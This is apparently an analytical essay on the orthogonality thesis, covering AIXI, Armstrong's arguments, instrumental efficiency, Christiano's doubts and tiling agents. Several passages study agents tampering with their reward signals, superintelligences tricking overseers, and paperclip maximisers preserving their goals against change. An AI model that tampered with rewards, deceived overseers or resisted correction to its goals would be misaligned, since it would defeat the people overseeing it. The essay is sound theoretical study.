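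The goal is the part in square brackets, the total reward. Because the reward is one of the agent's inputs, the original AIXI can have goals only about its inputs. Engineers could connect it to a counter that sent one unit of reward for each paperclip, and AIXI would make paperclips for as long as that was the best way to get reward. If making the counter send false signals became an easier way to get reward, it would do that instead. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) discusses this danger using the "Delusion Box", a thought experiment in which an agent alters its own sensory inputs to get the maximum reward. Hutter guessed that AIXI would probably not tamper with its reward system, since doing so would lead to its death and so to little reward in the long run. Even if he is right, AIXI would refrain for the sake of reward, so it is an example of a superintelligent reward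 seeker, not a paperclip maximiser.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) remove this restriction in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* by replacing the total reward with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions and inputs. They prove that a best policy exists for any such function that is continuous, which roughly means that events in the far future make less and less difference to the score.

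Without continuity, an agent may have no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and scores 1 − 1/*t* if it presses in round *t*. Pressing in round 2 scores 0.5, and pressing in round 100 scores 0.99. It is always better to wait one more round, but an agent that waits forever scores nothing, so there is no best policy. This hardly threatens the weak form of the thesis, because an agent that pressed the button in round 100 would still get within 1% of the upper limit.

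A more serious limit is that the utility function still scores only the agent's actions and perceptions, so a world full of paperclips and a perfect illusion of one would get the same score. For an agent to want the paperclips themselves, U has to score the worlds that the hypotheses describe, as it can in the general formula. Someone then has to specify what counts as a paperclip in each of those worlds. That is feasible if every hypothesis is in a known format, such as a list of every atom's position, but much harder if a hypothesis can be any program.

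### What unlimited computing power leaves unproved

No computer could run AIXI. Hutter describes it as "only limit-computable", meaning a program could get closer and closer to AIXI's choices without ever being able to tell that it had reached them. Researchers have built rough approximations, one of which learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error without being given the rules. But according to Genewein and colleagues, nobody has yet used the theory to derive practical algorithms that work at scale.

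AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only worlds that a program could simulate, and no program can simulate AIXI. Yudkowsky gives the example in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* that it can't recognise itself in a mirror. AIXI therefore doesn't show what would happen to the goals of an agent that could examine and rewrite itself.

There is even some doubt about how intelligent AIXI is. It gets the highest expected reward on average across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, but it doesn't necessarily do best in each one. The weights depend on which programs count as short, which depends on the choice of universal machine (roughly, the programming language). *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad choice can make AIXI behave very badly.

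In one example, AIXI begins with a strong belief that departing from an arbitrary routine will lead to zero reward forever. Suppose it gives that belief a weight of 10/11, on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1. Departing from the routine is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so AIXI will stick to the routine as long as it expects more than 0.1 from it. It never finds out that the belief is wrong, because it could test the belief only by departing from the routine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that giving AIXI extra reasons to explore can ease the problem.

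The fault in that example lies in the weights, not the utility function, so it gives no reason to think that wanting paperclips is harder than wanting anything else. It does mean that the formula doesn't guarantee intelligence. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong calls AIXI the best agent in theory, "up to a finite constant", which overstates what Hutter and others have proved.

The construction shows that, if we ignore limits on computing power, a very wide range of goals can be combined with the same powerful method of prediction and planning. It doesn't show that a machine small enough to exist could do the same. Arbital's answer is that there is no known reason why agents that maximise worthwhile happiness should have practical versions while paperclip maximisers do not. That is true, but it doesn't prove that a practical paperclip maximiser is possible. In the comments, Yudkowsky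 defended putting 99% confidence in the thesis, while Christiano was less confident than that even in a version that ignored efficiency.

### From ideal agents to ones we could build

In *General purpose intelligence* (2013), Armstrong tries to extend the thesis from ideal agents to real ones in three steps. He argues that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist in our universe, that humans could build human-level AI with a very wide range of goals if they could build it at all, and that the same is true of superintelligence.

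**Agents that could exist.** Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like agent the task of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the agent's own goal, G. The designer is impossible, but that doesn't matter, because if its design would work then the machine is possible. Someone who denies that such a machine could exist must, he says, accept all of the following:

1. No efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist.
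2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and vast resources.
4. A well-resourced human society that was highly motivated to achieve G itself could not do so.
5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No course of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could produce an efficient agent with goal G.
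7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

The list is weaker than it looks because its later claims follow from the first. Armstrong acknowledges this and includes them to show how strong the first claim is. If no efficient design exists, no designer will find one, however clever, so the claim about designers adds no evidence of its own.

Unlike the others, the fourth claim can be compared with history. Ancient Egypt, for example, put enormous skill and labour into building pyramids, and it is hard to believe that a human society couldn't organise itself around making paperclips too. But a society that made paperclips under threat would want them only as a means to survival, so it would be a rather indirect example of an agent with paperclips as its terminal goal.

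Armstrong argues that people who can build human-level AI could give it a goal similar to any that a human being has ever had, if necessary by copying a human brain in software. Human motives vary widely, even among scientists. He contrasts the humanitarian Darwin with the vindictive Newton, and includes people who did real evil, such as Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme. Armstrong starts from human motives because he doesn't want to rely on AI designs with a separate utility function that programmers could simply replace. Many possible AI systems, including neural networks, may not work that way.

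He then suggests ways to go beyond human goals. Designers could reward a saintly AI for becoming ever more saintly. They could introduce random errors into a program and then use artificial evolution to restore its intelligence, which would probably undo only some of the change in its goals. They could build an "anti-agent" that wants only to frustrate someone else's plans, even after that person has died. Or they could take a copy of a charity worker obsessed with saving lives and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips".

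The variety of human motives is good evidence that intelligence at our level doesn't tightly constrain goals. It doesn't show that an intelligent agent could want only paperclips, since as far as anyone knows no human ever has. To argue for that, Armstrong needs something like the operation on the charity worker, which he admits is more speculative.

**Superintelligence.** Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable here, because superintelligence would have to come from some process, such as repeated self-improvement, and that process might not be able to produce every goal. He lists what someone who denies the thesis at this level must accept:

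1. For some goal G, an agent that has G and can build a superintelligence can't build one that shares G, although such a superintelligence could exist.
2. G can't arise by accident, and mistakes by the designers don't much widen the range of possible goals.
3. Nobody can build an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions such as what a policy would lead to. If someone could, a human-level AI that wanted paperclips could ask it about each plan and follow the best one. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser.
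4. A superintelligence will always trick its overseers. Otherwise a committee of human-level AIs that wanted G could check its actions and keep it working towards G.
5. People could get an AI to work towards G for one day by promising it a reward afterwards, but they could not create an algorithm that does the same work and is then switched off. Otherwise they could run a fresh copy each day and never pay.
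6. An AI will always come to care about the real world for its own sake. Otherwise people could give it goals in a game that they controlled, and trade favours in the game for real-world advice.
7. No other trick for constraining a superintelligence's goals will ever work.

Some of these claims are easier to accept than others. Armstrong concedes that his argument from oversight fails if an AI could fool any group of human-level minds, and many people who worry about AI already believe that a superintelligence could outwit any overseers.

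It is harder to accept that nobody could build an Oracle. Any superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions, so it would be strange if nobody could use the same skill for a different goal. Someone who believes all superintelligences become moral could reply that a moral Oracle would refuse to help with harmful plans. But that reply assumes the convergence in dispute and gives no reason to expect a refusal when the question is only about paperclips.

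Armstrong also points out that if designers repeatedly fail to give an AI the goal they intended, the resulting goals could be more varied than the ones they intended. Such failures would therefore not be evidence that every superintelligence ends up with the same few goals.

An earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* concluded that humans who could build superintelligence could give it "more or less any goals". The published paper says only that there would be "extremely little constraint" on its goals. It adds that the arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for agents we could build, but do not prove it. This more cautious conclusion is right, because most of the arguments show only that denying the thesis has surprising consequences.

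### Would the same arguments show that a brilliant mind could believe 2 + 2 = 5?

An argument proves too much if it would work equally well for a conclusion that is clearly false. Arbital tests its own arguments for this flaw by replacing "wants paperclips" with "believes that 2 + 2 = 5".

The argument from the number of possible minds fails this test. If that number makes it likely that some mind wants paperclips, it makes it just as likely that some mind has this belief. Yudkowsky seems willing to accept this, because in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* he uses the trillion-bit count to argue that no argument could persuade every possible mind.

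A crude version of Hume's argument also fails, because it applies equally to the judgement that 2 + 2 = 4. In this version, something inside a mind causes it to judge curing cancer to be better than making paperclips, so a mind with different causes inside it could judge the other way.

The argument that planning is a factual matter is stronger, because it depends on a difference between goals and beliefs. An agent uses arithmetic to make forecasts. If it puts two paperclips in a box, adds two more and expects to find five, it will be wrong every time, and the same mistake will spoil its stock counts and engineering. But it can change how it ranks the possible results without changing any of its forecasts.

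The formula for an ideal agent also passes this test. It leaves the utility function open but not the sum of 2 and 2, because the agent needs correct arithmetic to calculate the value of each policy. An agent could have the goal of printing "2 + 2 = 5" as often as possible, but it would need to count correctly to do that well, so it would not believe what it printed.

### Circular preferences and the money pump

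Circular preferences are a harder test, because they concern what an agent wants and not what it believes. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. It will pay $1 to exchange any fruit for one that it prefers. It starts with an apple and $300, and meets a trader:

1. The trader offers a cherry for the apple. The agent prefers the cherry, so it pays $1 and has $299 left.
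2. The trader offers a banana for the cherry. The agent pays $1 and has $298 left.
3. The trader offers an apple for the banana. The agent pays $1 and has $297 left.

The agent has an apple again but is $3 poorer. After 100 rounds it has the apple and no money. Philosophers and economists call this a *money pump*.

A clever agent might foresee where the exchanges would lead and refuse the first one. But it would then keep the apple when it could have had a cherry, which it prefers, so it would no longer be acting on all its preferences. Even without traders, the agent has a problem if it is offered all three fruits at once. Whichever one it takes, it would rather have another, so there is no best choice for it to find, however intelligent it is.

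The argument from the number of possible minds supports circular preferences as much as it supports wanting paperclips, which is another sign that the argument is too crude. The formula for an ideal agent doesn't support circular preferences, because they would require U(apple) > U(banana) > U(cherry) > U(apple), which no three numbers satisfy. The argument from factual questions doesn't support them either. It relies on questions that have answers, such as "which plan produces the most paperclips?", and "which of these fruits do I most prefer?" has no answer if the preferences are circular.

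An agent could still trade in a circle on purpose. If its utility function scored whole histories and gave points for each exchange, it might pay $3 to end up with the apple it started with, as people pay to ride a merry-go-round. Its preferences between histories would be consistent, and the weak form of the thesis covers such a goal.

The commenter who brought up prime factorisation suspected that there may be theorems showing that enough intelligence restricts an agent's goals. The money pump suggests one such restriction, which is that an agent must rank outcomes consistently to pursue them well. This restricts the structure of the ranking but not which outcomes the agent ranks highly. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible meets the requirement, because it always ranks more paperclips above fewer.

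## Could a paperclip maximiser be as capable as any other agent?

An agent that always ranks more paperclips above fewer has a usable goal, but it might still be bad at achieving it. If the strong form is true, such an agent could do at least as well as one with the same resources that makes paperclips for pay. One reason to doubt this is that good human scientists are often curious. A machine that cared only about paperclips would seem to have no reason to study physics, so a curious machine should become more capable.

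But the machine can do science without valuing it. As with the hour of metallurgy, it only needs to expect that the work will lead to more paperclips. On Arbital, Yudkowsky adds that anyone who predicts the machine will fall behind because it studies paperclips instead of electromagnetism is claiming to know a better plan for making paperclips than the machine does.

### Research without curiosity

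An agent can work out what research is worth in paperclips. In the formal models that Bostrom describes, a piece of information is worth the expected result of the best decision made with it, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has time to dig in only one of two places. A known deposit holds enough iron for 500,000 paperclips. A nearby hill has a 50% chance of holding enough for 900,000 and a 50% chance of holding none, so its expected yield is 450,000. Without a survey, the agent chooses the known deposit. With a survey that reveals what is in the hill, it can dig there if there is iron and go back to the known deposit if there isn't:

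0.5 × 900,000 + 0.5 × 500,000 = 700,000

The geological survey is worth 200,000 paperclips, so the agent will carry it out if the resources it uses could make fewer paperclips than that. It will skip any survey that couldn't change its decision. A curious agent might carry out such a survey anyway and end up with fewer paperclips.

Bostrom allows that some agents might not pursue knowledge, since learning takes time and effort, and an agent with good advisers may not need to know much itself. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

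Yudkowsky's reply works for other mistakes too. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, he calls an agent instrumentally efficient, relative to you, if you can never think of a strategy that would achieve its goals better than its own. Suppose a critic predicts that a paperclip maximiser will follow plan X, and you think of a plan Y that seems to yield more paperclips. If the agent is efficient, then either it won't follow X, or Y has a flaw that you missed, or X is better than it looks. Most people are already in this position when they play a chess engine. If the engine makes a move that looks weak, they should conclude that they have overlooked something, as Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* recommends.

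So a lack of curiosity wouldn't handicap an efficient agent. But the argument assumes that a paperclip maximiser could be efficient, which is much of what the strong form claims. Yudkowsky grants that nobody knows of an instrumentally efficient agent outside very limited domains.

### Where curiosity does help

Real agents can't foresee everything, so a taste for novelty can be useful to them. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird looking for worms in three dead-end corridors. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird could plan only a certain number of steps ahead. If the nearest worm was further away than that, a bird that cared only about worms had no reason to choose one direction over another, so it wandered at random. The researchers then gave the bird an extra reward for actions it hadn't taken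 recently. It explored more systematically and ate more worms, in some cases as many as a bird without the extra reward that could plan two steps further. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, the extra reward no longer helped.

In a second experiment, the bird could see a worm only when it stood on the same spot. The bird that wanted only worms ate about 0.009 worms per 1,000 steps, while a bird acting at random ate 6. A bird with the best mixture of rewards, which gave much more weight to novelty than to eating, ate about 75. A bird with a better model, which kept track of where it had already looked, ate about 115.

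This is good evidence that a limited agent can serve a goal better if it also wants something else. It isn't evidence against paperclips in particular, since a bird that wanted to rescue the worms would have gained just as much from the extra reward. A clever paperclip maximiser that knew its foresight was limited could also explore as a matter of policy, without valuing exploration for its own sake. Sorg and colleagues expect extra rewards to help less as an agent becomes less limited. But no physical agent is entirely free of limits, so agents with mixed motives might keep a small advantage.

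### Investing and producing

Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a telescope maximiser each have 1,000 general-purpose machines and the same forecasts for the next five years. Each year, an agent can use its machines either to build more machines, which increases their number by 80%, or to make its product. A machine can make 1,000 paperclips or two telescopes in a year. Each agent cares only about the total number of paperclips or telescopes it has made by the end of the five years.

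It is always better to invest first and produce later, because the extra machines can then contribute to production. The agents therefore only have to decide how many years to invest, *k*. If a machine makes *c* units of the product a year, the total is:

1,000 × 1.8^*k* × (5 − *k*) × *c*

| Years investing | Machines afterwards | Years producing | Total paperclips | Total telescopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
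| 0 | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 4 | 7,200,000 | 14,400 |
| 2 | 3,240 | 3 | 9,720,000 | 19,440 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 2 | 11,664,000 | 23,328 |
| 4 | about 10,498 | 1 | 10,497,600 | about 20,995 |

Both agents do best by investing for three years and producing for two. The value of *c* doesn't affect this, because it multiplies every row equally. For the first three years nobody could tell the agents apart by watching them, though neither values machines for their own sake. If they had 20 years instead of five, their plans would match for the first 18.

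Economists call this pattern the turnpike. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) traces the name to Paul Samuelson and his co-authors, who compared the path of fastest growth to a fast road with a network of minor roads beside it. On a long journey, it is best to join the fast road wherever you start and finish, even if this adds a few miles at each end, but on a short journey the best route may not use it at all.

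Trélat and Zuazua prove a version of this for a standard class of control problems. When there is plenty of time, the best path stays very close to one steady state except near the beginning and the end. The start and finish can vary, but the quantity minimised along the way is held fixed. By analogy, we should expect agents that want different final outcomes to make matching plans, but not necessarily agents that also care about what happens on the way.

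The example also assumes that both agents have equally good forecasts. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some support for this by proving that an agent that does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The bound on the model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of planning the goals require, so it halves when they require four times as much. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that are partly hidden or random. The theorems concern agents that can pursue many different goals on request, whereas a paperclip maximiser has only one terminal goal. But it would have many instrumental goals, such as building mines and laboratories, and would need good forecasts for all of them.

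### Goals that lead to a different plan

An impatient agent would follow a different plan. Suppose a paperclip made in any year counts for only half as much as one made the year before. Investing for one year multiplies the number of machines by 1.8 but halves the value of what they make. Since 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is less than 1, the agent does best to start producing immediately and never invest.

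An agent that wants its land to remain a meadow, with as few machines on it as possible, would never invest either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model this kind of exception in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They divide the world into regions, and the agent's score is the sum of its scores for the final state of each region. Suppose the agent can take resources from a region without any lasting loss, and that these would let it do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. They prove that if the agent doesn't care about the region, every best plan takes resources from it.

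The result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little. If the resources would add 10 to its score elsewhere, and spoiling the region could lower its score by at most 8, the agent takes the resources. If spoiling the region could lower its score by 12, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may leave the region alone.

After three years the impatient agent and the meadow keeper would still have at most 1,000 machines each, while the other two would have 5,832. The first two would be less powerful, and rivals might later push them aside. But neither would have planned badly, since an agent paid to keep the meadow clear would also have built nothing. The strong form requires only that agents can be equally good at achieving their goals, not that all goals lead to equal power.

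Parity requires only that an agent can recognise and use whatever means serve its goal, not that most goals make power worth seeking. The argument for it can therefore survive some recent criticism of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different terminal goals would seek the same means, especially power. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence*, argues that the alarming conclusions lose their support once we spell out what it is to promote a goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version of the idea to show that AI systems would disempower humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that power is a convergent goal to some degree, but that this is more likely to predict what agents do if they have a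 chance of near-absolute power.

### Christiano's doubts

The agents discussed so far were assumed to plan without using any resources. A real mind needs time and memory to plan, and a large one has many parts that must work towards the same end. In the comments on the Arbital article, Christiano (2015) suggested several ways in which this could make some goals take more resources to pursue than others. He stressed that these were only possibilities, and that his main reason for doubt was how little anyone understood the matter.

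A paperclip maximiser might be at a disadvantage if processes inside it can spread without serving its goal. Suppose a planning routine gets more computing time whenever it reports a success. Routines that exaggerate their successes might then multiply, though they do nothing to help make paperclips. If the maximiser has to constantly suppress these routines, an agent whose only goal is to expand its own influence might have an advantage, because it could put in less effort and let its character change with whichever routines spread. Christiano allowed that any competent agent might need to suppress them anyway.

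He also thought that some useful algorithms might essentially work by optimising their own inputs, as AIXI does with its reward. Directing them at a goal in the outside world might take a constant fraction of the agent's resources, such as 5%, however large the agent became. A fixed amount of work, by contrast, would become negligible as the agent grew, since 1,000 hours of checking is 10% of 10,000 hours of computing but only 0.1% of a million.

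The remaining doubt in his Arbital comment is about how deeply a goal must be built into a system's parts. Perhaps engineers can't build large all-purpose parts and direct them at any goal, because each part's behaviour already has to reflect the goal. In that case, more complex goals would require more resources. Suppose each part gives the goal a billionth of its storage, the share in Christiano's example. A paperclip goal that takes 5,000 bits to specify would fit into any part with at least 5 trillion bits of storage. A goal that takes 1,000,000 bits would fit only into parts with at least 200 times that much storage, and smaller parts would have to work without it.

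The agent could instead store a short pointer to its goal, such as "whatever is written in that envelope". But if even the shortest pointer takes more space than the simplest goals, an agent with a complex goal still needs more space than an agent with the simplest. This fits Christiano's view that the thesis is more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

Experience with machine learning gives this last doubt some support. *Orthogonality is expensive* explains that a system with a separate world model, planner and reward function can exchange one goal for another, but planning afresh at every step takes a great deal of computing. Engineers often prefer to train a policy that goes directly from situations to actions, which takes much less. The goal then shapes everything the system learns, and a policy trained for one reward may be very bad at getting another. Engineers could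 presumably train a policy for paperclips too, so the extra computing needed to keep goals separate from planning doesn't make paperclips a worse goal than any other. But it suggests that efficient agents may not have a goal that can be replaced on its own, as ideal agents do, so we can't assume that what is true of ideal agents is true of efficient ones.

### Yudkowsky's answers

In the comments, Yudkowsky mostly tried to find out what Christiano had in mind. His fullest answer to such doubts is in Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, where he compares a paperclip maximiser with an agent that wants to hoard resources for their own sake. To make paperclips on a vast scale, an agent must get control of matter, which requires exploring space, which requires building probes, and so on down to laying the next 20 sets of rails for a cart of titanium.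 It has to carry out each step without spoiling the larger plan. The hoarder needs almost exactly the same steps and has to coordinate them just as carefully. Most of the work goes into tasks like designing probes and factories, so the paperclip maximiser's one extra aim at the end of the chain should make little difference.

Yudkowsky points out that an agent can make most small choices without consulting its terminal goal. The part that lays the rails can do its job without considering what the titanium is for. The exception is a part that searches so widely for solutions that it might, for instance, build an independent superintelligence that wants only to lay rails. Yudkowsky uses chess programs to illustrate the benefits of a single goal. The most efficient ones have looked for the move that gives the best chance of winning, rather than combining rival parts that try to protect the queen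 no matter what or to control the centre.

This answers the doubt about goal content well, at least for goals as simple as paperclips. It is less convincing about processes that favour their own spread, because the parts of a chess program cannot multiply and crowd each other out.

Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that some goals take more computation to pursue. An agent that wanted people to flourish might have to check that none of its own computing processes were sentient, which he supposes would take 5% more computation. He argues that the agent would be right to accept this, because the alternative is to build subagents that need less computation but hoard resources and never give them back. This explains why a capable agent would accept the extra computation, but doesn't remove it. If the extra amount never shrank, the thesis would be false by Christiano's standard, which requires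 the gap to vanish, but still true by Yudkowsky's looser one.

Yudkowsky thought an agent with 95% efficiency and equal technology would be at no disadvantage in colonising other galaxies. He thought the same about taking over the world during explosive growth in AI, and expected little disadvantage if AI developed slowly. Christiano preferred the stricter standard because people easily persuade themselves that one approach is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. They are less likely to make this mistake if they aim for a gap that vanishes. Even if the thesis required only 50% efficiency, Christiano thought 99% confidence in it was far too high, though he would have called that version "very likely".

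### How much would a small handicap matter?

Christiano's toy model is a race between two projects, with productivity following a log-normal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation is a factor of two, so about two thirds of projects fall between half and twice the typical productivity. In this model, a project with a 5% handicap has a 48% chance of winning.

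Christiano doesn't show his working, but his answer follows if the two projects vary independently:

1. A factor of two is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 on the logarithmic scale.
2. The difference between two independent projects has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.980.
3. The handicap is ln 0.95 ≈ −0.051.
4. Dividing the handicap by the standard deviation gives −0.051 / 0.980 ≈ −0.052.
5. The chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below −0.052 is about 0.479, or 48%.

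The same method gives the chance of winning for other handicaps:

| Efficiency compared with the rival | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 95% | 48% |
| 90% | 46% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 10% | 1% |

Christiano was considering a handicap for the project with human values, and after allowing for his other views he estimated the resulting loss at perhaps tenths of a percent. The figures are the same if the paperclip maximiser has the handicap instead. For the inefficiency of strange goals to keep us safe, the strong form would have to fail by much more, with something closer to a tenfold loss in efficiency.

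The result depends on how much luck is involved. If productivity typically varied by only 10%, instead of a factor of two, the same 5% handicap would reduce the chance of winning to about 35%. If the variation stayed at a factor of two but the race had 100 independent rounds, and the agent with the highest average log productivity won, the chance would be about 30%.

A handicap can also compound. In Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano estimates that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply a group's relative influence by 30 to 1,000 over a decade. He thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap between safe and unsafe AI, but probably couldn't handle a tenfold one.

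A 5% gap compounds much more slowly. If one group's resources grow by 4% a year and another's by 3.8%, the slower group loses about 2% of its relative position in ten years and about 18% in a century. After a thousand years it would lose about 85%, if neither group changed its goals or found a better way to pursue them.

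## Would an agent that can examine and rewrite itself keep an arbitrary goal?

An agent that can rewrite its own code can change its goals as well as its skills. A sceptic might therefore accept that an intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist for a while, but expect it to study itself, notice that its goal is pointless and choose a better one. The usual reply is that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to keep that goal.

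### Gandhi and the murder pill

Arbital explains the reply with a thought experiment. Gandhi doesn't want people to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. He predicts that he would murder people if he took it, and he thinks those deaths would be bad, so he refuses.

Gandhi's wish that nobody be murdered is enough reason for him to keep his values, whether or not he cares about keeping them for their own sake. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become benevolent because its benevolent future self would make fewer paperclips. An agent has *reflective stability* if it would keep its present goals after examining itself, even when free to rewrite itself. *Goal preservation* means that an agent protects its present goals because losing them would make them less likely to be achieved.

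Bostrom regards an agent's motive to preserve its terminal goals as in a sense more basic than its motive to survive. A program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, so long as some copy keeps working towards its goal. The motive doesn't extend to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will keep changing as it learns.

People often seem relaxed about changes in their own values. Bostrom suggests this may be because we don't know exactly what our values are. He also mentions people who don't especially like children but decide to have one, expecting that they will come to love the child for its own sake. They may already value becoming someone who loves a child, or the experience of being a parent. A paperclip maximiser has no other values that would make changing its goal attractive.

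### Scoring a successor

We can treat a rewritten agent as a successor that the present agent chooses whether to create. The present agent gives each possible successor *s* a value:

Value(*s*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*) × U₀(*o*)

This is the usual expected utility, with successors in place of actions. U₀ is the agent's current utility function. The successor's own utility function affects the result only by changing what the successor would do.

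Suppose a paperclip maximiser is choosing between two successors that are equally intelligent:

| Successor's goal | Paperclips made | People helped |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 10,000,000 | 0 |
| Benevolence | 200,000 | 50,000 |

The present agent counts only paperclips, so it compares 10,000,000 paperclips with 200,000 and keeps its goal. A benevolent agent with the same two options would compare 0 with 50,000 and also keep its goal. Each can predict that the other would choose differently, and neither is wrong about the facts.

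On Arbital's account, a paperclip maximiser judges a new piece of code by how many paperclips will result from running it, not by whether the code or the maximiser's goal is justified. The sceptic expected the maximiser to notice that its goal is pointless. But even if it correctly concluded that humans have much better reasons for their goals, this wouldn't change how many paperclips it expects from running the code or from not running it.

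However, the agent would give up its goal if doing so led to enough extra paperclips. If someone credibly offered it 12,000,000 paperclips in return for becoming benevolent, the total would be 12,200,000 and it would accept. So the argument implies that agents change their goals only when their present goals favour the change.

According to Arbital, the same argument doesn't protect false beliefs. An agent that thinks the sky is green would expect a successor that thought it was blue to be wrong, so it seems the agent should refuse to change its mind. But an agent unsure of the sky's colour expects its sensors to give different readings in different possible worlds, and can see that a successor that responds to the readings will do better. An agent that wants paperclips has no similar reason to build a successor that would drop the goal after a certain reading, because it wouldn't expect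 that to lead to more paperclips.

### Taking risks with a goal

Unlike Gandhi, who knew exactly what the pill would do, an agent rewriting its own code may not know what effect a change will have. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can adopt an upgrade that would raise its output from 10,000,000 paperclips to 30,000,000, but has a 10% chance of corrupting its goal so that it makes none. The expected output with the upgrade is 0.9 × 30,000,000 = 27,000,000, so the agent accepts it.

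Suppose an agent that wants to maximize paperclips accepts ten upgrades, each of which triples the number it can make but has a 10% chance of changing its goal. The chance that it keeps its goal through all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The upgrades are still worth the risk by the agent's current goal, because a successor that kept the goal would make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as many paperclips. An agent that values its goal highly and reasons correctly can therefore choose upgrades that will probably change that goal.

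If better checking reduced the risk to 1% per upgrade, the agent's chance of keeping its goal through all ten upgrades would rise from about 35% to about 90%, and its expected output would rise by a factor of about 2.6. The agent should therefore be willing to put considerable effort into finding out what its successors would do.

A benevolent agent would face the same risks if its goal were equally easy to corrupt, so they don't by themselves count against the strong form.

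### Tiling agents

Researchers have tried to specify agents that could trust their successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, model self-modification with "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Those agents approve others like themselves, and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Their agents act only on proof. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that in such a system, one agent can trust another if it can prove that the other's conclusions will be true. This is more demanding than checking a single decision because, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the first agent has to affirm in advance that every such judgement the second might make will be correct.

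The difficulty comes from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let T be a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem, if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T also proves X itself. The obstacle then arises as follows:

1. An agent takes an action only if it can prove from T that the action is safe, where "safe" means that it serves the agent's goal.
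2. It designs a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.
3. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do. It knows only that the successor will have a proof from T that each action is safe.
4. To approve the successor, it has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe".
5. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that step from T only if it can already prove from T that the action is safe. But then it would have to check the successor's actions itself, and the point of building the successor was to avoid that.

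T's axioms also cannot include a general rule that whatever T proves is true. Applied to the statement "0 = 1", the rule would give "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, and anything follows from a contradiction.

The agent could instead build a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose each level of axioms adds the assumption that everything provable at the level below is true. An agent at level 5 can approve a successor at level 4, which can approve one at level 3, and so on. After five rewrites the agent has reached level 0 and can't approve another successor in this way. It has kept its goal, but each version could prove less than the one before.

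This is called the Löbian obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that it affects several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper also presents two logics that avoid the obstacle while keeping a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief.

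The obstacle is that an agent must prove it can trust its successor, and none of the five steps depends on what the agent wants. A machine devoted to human welfare would meet this obstacle at the same point as a paperclip maximiser, and so would a machine that made paperclips for pay, if it wanted to build a successor that would keep earning. The obstacle therefore doesn't support the idea that reflection favours benevolence.

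### Ways around the obstacle

The 2013 tiling work included two partial solutions. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, each gives an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, takes another route, which others had suggested. Instead of attempting a direct proof of safety, the agent proves that proofs of safety will exist later. That seems to be enough for basic tiling.

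Agents could also give up the demand for proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than statistical calculations, since both depend on assumptions about how likely different environments are. An agent that is 99.9% confident in its successor might reasonably go ahead and create it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But avoiding the obstacle isn't enough to show that such agents would keep their goals, and Armstrong offered no result showing this.

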